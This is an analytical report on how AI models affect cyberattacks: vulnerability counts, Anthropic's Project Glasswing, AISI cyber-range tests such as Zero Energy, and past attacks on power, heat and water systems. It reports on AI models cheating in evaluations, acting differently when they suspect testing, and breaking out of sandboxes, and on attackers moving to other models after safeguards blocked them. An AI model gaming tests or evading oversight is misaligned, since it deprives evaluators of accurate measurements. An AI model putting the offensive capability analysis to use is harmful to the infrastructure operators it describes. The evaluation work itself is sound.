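The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, gained 100,222 entries in 2026 up to 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this count, from VulnCheck, with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI accounts for most of what the company is seeing. The 2026 count was already far above the median forecast of about 59,000 for the full year, which an international association of security teams had given in February (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026).

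Software companies found many of the new flaws themselves. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, a record at the time and nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update of its Chrome browser, including 401 that its own staff had reported. A long list of patches can therefore mean that a company is getting better at finding its mistakes before attackers do.

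VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. The share was similar for flaws found with AI, of which attackers exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, in the first half of 2026.

Attacks can increase even if the percentage of flaws that are exploitable in practice stays the same. If that share is 1.4%, attackers have about 670 flaws to use out of 48,150, and about 1,400 out of 100,222. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws did not grow that fast in the first half of the year, gaining nearly 500 compared with 884 in the whole of 2025. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as before. The US government's list showed no rise by July.

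The percentage also depends heavily on what people count. Woollacott reports that Google's figure was only 0.23%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate the percentage of published flaws that are exploited, partly because more organisations can now add flaws to the catalogue. This increases the number published without making attacks more or less common.

These figures are a poor guide to what states are doing, because they too miss the most careful intelligence services. A spy agency may also need only one exploit for one network, and may keep it unused for years. Damage depends much more on which flaws attackers have than on what percentage of flaws they exploit, as Log4j showed.

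### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave large companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find zero-days and write exploits for them by itself. The aim was to let them fix important software before attackers had similar models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) mentions one flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, which could have let criminals run convincing fake bank websites.

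Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software and reported the flaws it found to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the software. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97 (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087, of which they had patched 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws left unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

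The models had also listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic says this human review slows the process most. Maintainers can ask for the raw findings, so some of the reports Anthropic now sends are unreviewed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was scathing. It counted only 217 fixes and found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, so it has a commercial reason to be combative.

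VulnCheck also cited more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The worry is reasonable, but the duplicates are weak evidence for it because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings duplicated other findings by Anthropic.

The complaint about wasted effort is stronger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it makes the project's claims hard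 to check.

Maintainers need time to act on even good reports. A serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch, according to Techzine, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. Users then have to install the patch, a step Anthropic's figures do not cover.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Many people expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. An attacker needs only a working exploit to use a flaw, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, release it and get users to install it. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. In June, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic's backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear and asked how many of the flaws attackers would find in the meantime. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that three teams independently found the PHP flaws within about five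 weeks, which suggests that attackers could find flaws in the backlog before they are fixed. Every patch also gives a system like exploit_agent information it can use to build an exploit.

This argument assumes that attackers have models about as good as the defenders' and can turn the flaws they find into reliable exploits. Neither is certain. Anthropic had seen no malicious hacking with its Mythos models as of August 2026, and PHP2Shell proved hard to exploit even after it became public. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thought that advanced models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. Any early advantage for attackers is not yet large enough to be obvious in the public counts.

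The hope that defenders will eventually win depends on each program having a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 that AI can find, and its developers find and fix 80. An attacker whose model would have found 20 of the original 100, chosen at random, can now expect to find only four. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the attacker may find even fewer. Developers can also check new code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser and has argued that AI could eventually end zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

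That works only if developers fix flaws faster than they add new ones, which is less certain now that AI helps them write much more code. Users also have to install the fixes. Browsers are the most favourable case, because they have well-funded developers and usually update themselves. Many PHP servers have neither advantage, and the owner of an old firewall may not know that it runs PHP.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will probably depend on the kind of software. Well-maintained products could become much harder to attack within a few years, while neglected ones become easier to attack because AI makes their flaws easier to find and nobody fixes them. State-backed actors can target whichever product is weakest, so a safer browser will do little to protect an organisation whose firewall hasn't been updated for years.

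## What capability tests show about model effectiveness

State-backed hackers' AI agents often need only easy targets, such as old software and leaked passwords. Researchers test how AI would do against stronger defences by giving models practice targets and recording how far they get. In November 2026, an OpenAI model took over a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts. However, no people were defending that network, and most known attackers use weaker models than those that do best in tests.

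### What makes a model effective for an attacker

The simplest measure of a model's effectiveness is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches its goal. Researchers also measure how long a task the model can finish without help, because a model that can find one flaw may still fail to complete a 30-step attack. They usually express a task's length as the time a human expert would need.

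Cost matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At $85 an attempt, each success costs an average of $85 ÷ 0.3, or about $283.

Retrying helps less if a model keeps failing at the same thing. Suppose models A and B both succeed in half of their attempts against ten networks. Model A always gets into the same five, while model B has an even chance against any of the ten on each attempt. A hacker who keeps retrying will eventually get into all ten with model B, but never more than five with model A. Testers therefore need to know how often a model succeeds against each target, as well as its average score.

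On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert defenders, who then lock the attacker out. If each failure has a 20% chance of doing this, a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 68% chance of getting in before it is locked out (0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.8)). If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, the model's chance of getting in falls to 46%, even with unlimited attempts. Stealth can therefore matter as much as skill, although it is what capability tests measure least.

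### Puzzles and simulated networks

Many of the most useful results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its shorter tests are puzzles that each require one or two skills, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Their difficulty ranges from the level of a technical person who knows little about security to that of an expert with at least ten years' experience.

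Models have improved quickly on the hardest, expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on them and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

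An intrusion requires a model to combine many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI thinks this would take an expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

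In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office network and never reached the control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

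Both ranges contained weaknesses that AISI had planted. They had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, addresses some of these limitations. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route through it. The NCSC helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including a dedicated machine for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that detects malware.

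The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. They received this goal and nothing else, and worked without human help.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
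| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI had spent five months building the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a 75% chance of success per attempt would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes are strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because every attempt had the same target.

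The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Mitrokotsa's objection to the GTG-1002 case, that ordinary scripts could be similarly efficient, would be hard to defend here.

But an error in the range's router gave the models an advantage by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledged they started from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked patches released from September onwards.

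Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once an attacker has a foothold than of whether the model can gain one. The recent campaigns with ARTEX suggest that state-backed hackers can often gain the foothold themselves with an old password or key.

AISI has so far published results on the Zero Energy range only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI, 2026). Until it does, the results cannot be used to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4.

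### Developers' own results

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could find 1,829 already published software flaws. It found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A test of published flaws can overstate ability if a model read about some of them during training.

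A score this close to 100% can also understate progress. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more of the flaws than Mythos 5.1, but Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said it had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so Grinstead is not a neutral judge. Still, finding new flaws in a heavily checked browser is a harder test than finding old ones that somebody has already described.

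Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5, an earlier model, that it had improved at finding flaws but was "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A system card describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic says it now also uses two academic tests of exploit-writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because no earlier public test was hard enough for Mythos Preview.

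OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's ability more broadly, saying that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's assessment, though Zero Energy is only one such system.

### How long a task models can complete

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests, meaning it would succeed about 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

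In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a pace that would increase it nearly sixfold in a year. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold in a year.

Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the best models Lyptus tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. The non-profit METR measures software engineering, which overlaps with hacking, and its data imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

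The two studies agree more closely on the trend than on the horizons themselves. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a 50% horizon of six minutes in June 2025. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would mean a doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Much of the apparent jump must therefore come from differences in the tasks and methods, so the two figures can't be combined to give a valid growth rate.

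AISI's tasks are too short to measure the time horizons of the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and even the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) instead compared results across many tests. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. AISI could not tell whether such models marked a faster trend or a single jump. Two further models have since solved Zero Energy, a much harder problem, which makes the faster trend more likely but does not give researchers a time horizon to add to the curve.

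### What the tests leave out

The largest omission is a security team that responds to the attack. Zero Energy had software that could block malicious programs, but nobody investigated alarms, disconnected machines or changed passwords during a typical 15-hour attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The scores therefore overstate what a model would achieve against a company that watches its network closely.

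Short tests are an even worse guide to pre-positioning. If defenders have a 1% chance of discovering an intruder each day, the intruder has a 16% chance of staying hidden for 180 days (0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16). If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1%, its chance of staying hidden rises to 84%. That difference would decide whether an operation like Volt Typhoon's succeeded, but testers would need hundreds of day-long attempts to see it.

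The tests probably also overstate ability because real plants have unfamiliar equipment. A plant may contain machines from several makers and decades, with local modifications that no manual describes. Cooling Tower is a single seven-step simulation, so it cannot cover much of that variety.

Some tests may also reward shortcuts. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that exploits a mistake in the test may look more skilled than it is. But exploiting a misconfigured router is a useful skill for an attacker even if the test's designers didn't intend it as a way in, because real administrators misconfigure routers too.

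Other limitations make the tests understate ability. In its puzzles, AISI usually caps the tokens a model can use, although AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI gave the models a fairly simple agent framework in its time-horizon tests, and nobody corrected them when they went wrong. State-backed hackers can spend more, build better frameworks and step in when an agent gets stuck.

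Zero Energy was also tidier than most real networks. It had no employees to deceive, no forgotten servers and no cloud accounts, and the models had no internet access. Haigh noted that many live company networks may be less secure. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for the models' ability to solve technical problems inside a network, but the same score could easily overstate how often they would complete a secret operation against alert defenders.

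None of these tests measures how well a model can make political judgments, such as which service to disrupt, when to disrupt it and how the other government would respond. That matters little when people direct the operation, because officials can make those decisions themselves, but it would matter a great deal if a government let agents choose their own targets.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. It is unclear whether such suspicion raises or lowers test scores.

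### The models attackers actually use

The hackers described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking between December 2025 and August 2026 that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Similarly, ARTEX installations most often ran cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's.

Limited availability explains part of this. Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved organisations. Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards, had existed for less than three months when the period ended (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June). The safeguards probably also discouraged some hackers, and others may have escaped Anthropic's notice.

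The absence of Mythos is also less reassuring than it was. In November, Anthropic said in a footnote that Mythos 5.2 was roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber tests, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Check Point saw one ARTEX operator use Opus 5.5, but the model's safeguards interfered and the operator switched to Chinese models.

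Many attackers have had little reason to seek a stronger model. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much more capable model, typically needed five times as long to take over Zero Energy because it was a harder target.

This fits the NCSC's observations, reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, that agent frameworks have recently made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers still exploit old weaknesses. The field evidence therefore shows how cheap models affect badly protected organisations, and Zero Energy indicates what the best models might do to better-protected ones.

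### When today's best abilities become cheap

Open-weight models are already far cheaper to run than Opus. An attempt at a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

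The extra attempts help only if the model can do every step of the attack. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier. A cheap model that sometimes succeeds is a good choice against thousands of weak networks, but if an attack needs a step the model cannot do, all 71 attempts will probably fail at that step.

That obstacle may not last long. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Even a ten-month lag would put it in July 2027. Haigh expects models with comparable cyber abilities to become openly available during 2027.

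The estimate could be premature. AISI based it on models that had caught up with those released before Mythos Preview, and cautioned that open-weight developers might not match the larger gains that followed. The gap was also wider on cyber ranges than on puzzles. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models.

Once such a model is available, its developer can't withdraw it. Governments that lack a leading AI company would gain the most, since a government that already has access to the best models doesn't need to wait for one to become available.

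The new victims of an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would mostly be organisations that protect their networks well but do not monitor them closely. Suppose that, of 1,000 organisations, 400 have weaknesses that today's cheap models can use, another 400 resemble Zero Energy, and the other 200 are similar but also have a security team that responds within minutes. The open-weight model could double the number within reach from 400 to 800. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking each of the 400 newly exposed organisations once would cost about $67,000, which is trivial for a state. Nobody has yet shown whether such a model could also get past the security teams at the remaining 200.

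## From network access to the disruption of physical services

If a model took over a power company's entire office network, the power would stay on because separate computers, known as operational technology, control the circuit breakers, pumps and turbines. Staff can often run these machines by hand if those computers fail. Models have completed one simulated attack on industrial equipment, but an attack on a real site requires several more steps. In most known cases of disruption, the victims restored service within hours.

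### The steps after getting in

Most physical processes run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors, open valves and start pumps. Operators watch and adjust them through screens. A careful company keeps this equipment on a separate network, so an attacker who has stolen an office password still has to find a way into that network. Many water utilities instead leave the equipment exposed to the internet. CISA saw hackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA*.

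The attackers then have to learn what each controller does. They may know how to switch on "output 7" without knowing whether it drives a pump, a valve or a warning lamp. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reports that the Russian hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 needed about five months to reach the control systems. Access to the operators' screens was not enough to cut the power, so they needed another 14 months to learn how to operate the systems.

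Safety equipment makes lasting damage harder to cause than an outage. If a machine overheats or a tank overfills, a protective relay or shutdown program should stop the process before anything breaks. An attacker who wants to wreck a machine usually has to disable these protections, which isn't necessary to cause an outage.

Hackers linked to Iran have already tampered with such protections. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies, describes a victim whose controller kept working normally after the hackers changed its program. The new code overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The hackers also disabled shutdown and alarm logic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that operators might then fail to notice dangerous chemical levels.

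Timing affects how much harm an outage does. A second attack on Ukraine's grid, in December 2016, cut the power just before midnight, when most businesses were closed and most people were asleep. The attackers who hit Polish energy sites in December 2025 chose a week of snowstorms and low temperatures, when a loss of heating could have been dangerous.

Finally, the attackers have to stop the staff from restoring service. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, they flooded the companies' phone lines with calls and, 90 minutes into the outage, deleted the data on the affected computers. Employees still restored the power by switching to manual control.

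### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

The 2015 attack left 230,000 people in western Ukraine without power for up to six hours. Maschmeyer attributes it to Sandworm, a group in Russia's military intelligence service that spent 19 months preparing and then disconnected about 30 substations. The lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption. The power companies had all noticed the intrusion months earlier but not acted on it, so the hackers owed much of their success to luck.

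For the second attack, Sandworm built malware that could in theory have done lasting damage by disabling protective relays. The malware shut down a substation near Kyiv, but the hackers had missed a quirk in how the equipment handled network addresses, so it could not process some of their commands. The grid company had learned from the first attack and restored full power in 75 minutes.

Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for this attack, including the 19 months before the first attack, so the more ambitious malware took about 12 more months. Both attacks came before the current generation of language models, and Maschmeyer reports no use of AI.

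### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers damaged controllers where the farms connect to the grid. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity.

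At the large heat plant, the attackers had spent a long time stealing operational information and had obtained privileged accounts, but security software blocked the program they meant to use to destroy the plant's data.

They got further at a smaller plant that heats about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they entered a wind farm's network, crossed from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator managed, and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. After a week of looking around, they stopped several other controllers and locked them with new passwords. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

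The attackers also gave network devices unreachable addresses to slow the repairs. But the staff reset the controllers and loaded backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant initially blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. Some sabotage may never enter the public record because the victims mistake it for an accident.

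CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of the group Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links that group to Russia's FSB, but notes that other companies suspected Sandworm. Neither CERT Polska's summary of the first investigation nor the follow-up mentions AI. The follow-up concludes that the attackers automated their changes to the network devices, but an ordinary script can do that.

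### Volt Typhoon's unused access

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside American infrastructure, has prepared for longer than any of these attackers but has caused no publicly known disruption. In February 2024, US agencies warned that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believed the group was preparing to move from office networks to operational technology in a crisis or war. It relied on valid accounts and tools already present in the victims' networks, and the agencies did not report use of AI.

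Outsiders cannot tell how many of the later steps the group has completed. In five years inside a utility's office network, it may have learned a great deal about how the utility works, or only about its email and billing.

### American water and a British generator in July 2026

In late July 2026, the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, stopped working. The town's about 1,700 residents drew on a reserve tank until workers took manual control of the pump a couple of hours later, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Other towns had similar trouble within days. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a count by the think tank CSIS of 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and six across Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama.

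The attackers changed the controllers' addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some places lost water pressure or had flooding, according to *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026). Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

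By mid-August the US government had not officially named a culprit. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that the evidence points to Iran, partly because of its record of attacking water systems, including a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's supply. Investigators considered whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

At around the same time, a cyberattack stopped a small British gas generator for four days. A Western official suspected Iran, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ* (2026). The stoppage lasted far longer than either Ukrainian one, but the public hardly noticed because the rest of the grid kept running. The British government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*.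 Nobody has published how the attackers did it.

The published accounts of these July attacks do not report any use of AI. In August, US authorities claimed that hackers targeting Siemens controllers were using AI tools to write exploitation scripts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*. However, the FBI's notice on the July attacks concerned Rockwell Automation controllers, so the August claim doesn't establish that AI was used in those attacks.

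| Case | Known preparation | Physical effect | Recovery | AI use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Six hours | No |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About 12 months more | One substation near Kyiv shut down | 75 minutes | No |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years at some victims | None publicly known | None needed so far | No |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, 2025 | Not stated | Remote control lost, production continued | Not stated | No |
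| Poland, smaller heat plant, 2025 | At least 11 days | Turbine stopped, customers unaffected | Short, exact time not stated | No |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Not established | Failed pumps, lost pressure, some flooding | A couple of hours in Braham, longer elsewhere | Not for the July attacks |
| British generator, 2026 | Not published | One small generator stopped | Four days | No |

### What CyberAv3ngers asked and built

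The best evidence that people who attack infrastructure consult AI models comes from CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In November 2023 it broke into a water authority's controllers in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made them display anti-Israel messages. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) also mentions a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, the following month.

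OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to belong to the group. The users had asked ChatGPT to list electricity companies, contractors and common controllers in Jordan, to provide default passwords for industrial equipment, and to help with their code. OpenAI believed the answers gave them only limited help, which they could have got from a search engine and free tools.

Later reports of Iranian hackers using AI to research electricity systems can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they may describe a case that was already reported. A TrendAI review that LBC covered in October 2026 describes questions to ChatGPT about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan, but these appear to be from the 2024 case.

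According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42 reported in November 2026 that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months assembling rented servers with engineering software for several manufacturers' controllers. The group's targets included US water utilities and the British energy sector. It didn't need a zero-day because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

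A few days later, Axios reported that the group was building AI models into its attack infrastructure. According to *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* (2026), which relayed the report on the Israeli news site Ynet, Recorded Future saw signs that the hackers use LiteLLM, a free tool for reaching many models through one interface. Researchers also found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude. Nobody has shown that a model took part in the attacks.

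An attack on refrigeration in France comes closest to connecting AI with physical damage. In October 2026, hackers disrupted cooling at more than 700 French businesses, which spoiled food and caused fires. France blamed the Revolutionary Guard. An Israeli cyber expert told NPR that AI had helped the attackers quickly understand how to disrupt industrial cooling. This assessment is plausible, but it is one person's opinion, and the published account does not give the evidence behind it.

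### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma" is the best-known explanation of why cyberattacks on physical services have achieved less than many people expected. Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control because they have to work secretly through machines that somebody else designed and can repair.

Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with the number of targets. Control is how well the hackers command the system they have entered and the consequences of what they do there. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attacking more targets makes it more likely that one will raise the alarm. If hackers want precise effects, they need more time or fewer targets.

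Sandworm's NotPetya took only about six months and did enormous damage, but it spread far beyond its makers' control. BadRabbit, a more restrained operation a few months later, took 12 months and stayed under control, but achieved little. Stuxnet was both precise and destructive, and took about five years.

These cases fit the theory, but Maschmeyer tested it on only five operations, all against one country and four by the same group. The 2016 blackout was also short partly because the grid company had gained experience from the first one, a reason unrelated to any trade-off the attackers faced. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that the theory's low estimate of what such operations can achieve ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that such operations tend to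 become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant is a useful test of Maschmeyer's theory because it was not in the original sample. The attackers stopped a turbine 11 days after they began scanning the private network, a tiny fraction of the time Sandworm took in 2015. But they failed to connect to some of the equipment, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete, and they could not keep the turbine off for long. They gained speed at the expense of intensity and control, as the theory would predict.

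### Which of the three AI could improve

AI is most likely to help attackers by speeding up preparation, because much of that work is reading manuals and writing code. The industrial security company Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes, according to Ynet. An attacker would probably gain less, because Claroty's researchers had already done the work, so they knew the question was worth asking and could recognise a correct answer.

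The slowest remaining step would then limit the speed of the whole operation. To illustrate with an invented split, suppose the attackers spent six of the 19 months before the 2015 blackout testing equipment and observing how the companies worked, and AI could not have shortened that work. If AI made the other 13 months of work ten times as fast, the operation would still take 1.3 + 6 = 7.3 months, or about 2.6 times as fast overall.

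Control is harder to improve because it depends on facts about a particular site. Hackers can steal files that contain some of these facts. The Iranian-linked group in the FBI's advisory copied controllers' project files before changing them, and a model could probably help interpret such files. But the files may not show that staff bypassed a faulty valve years ago, or that the night shift knows how to run the pump by hand.

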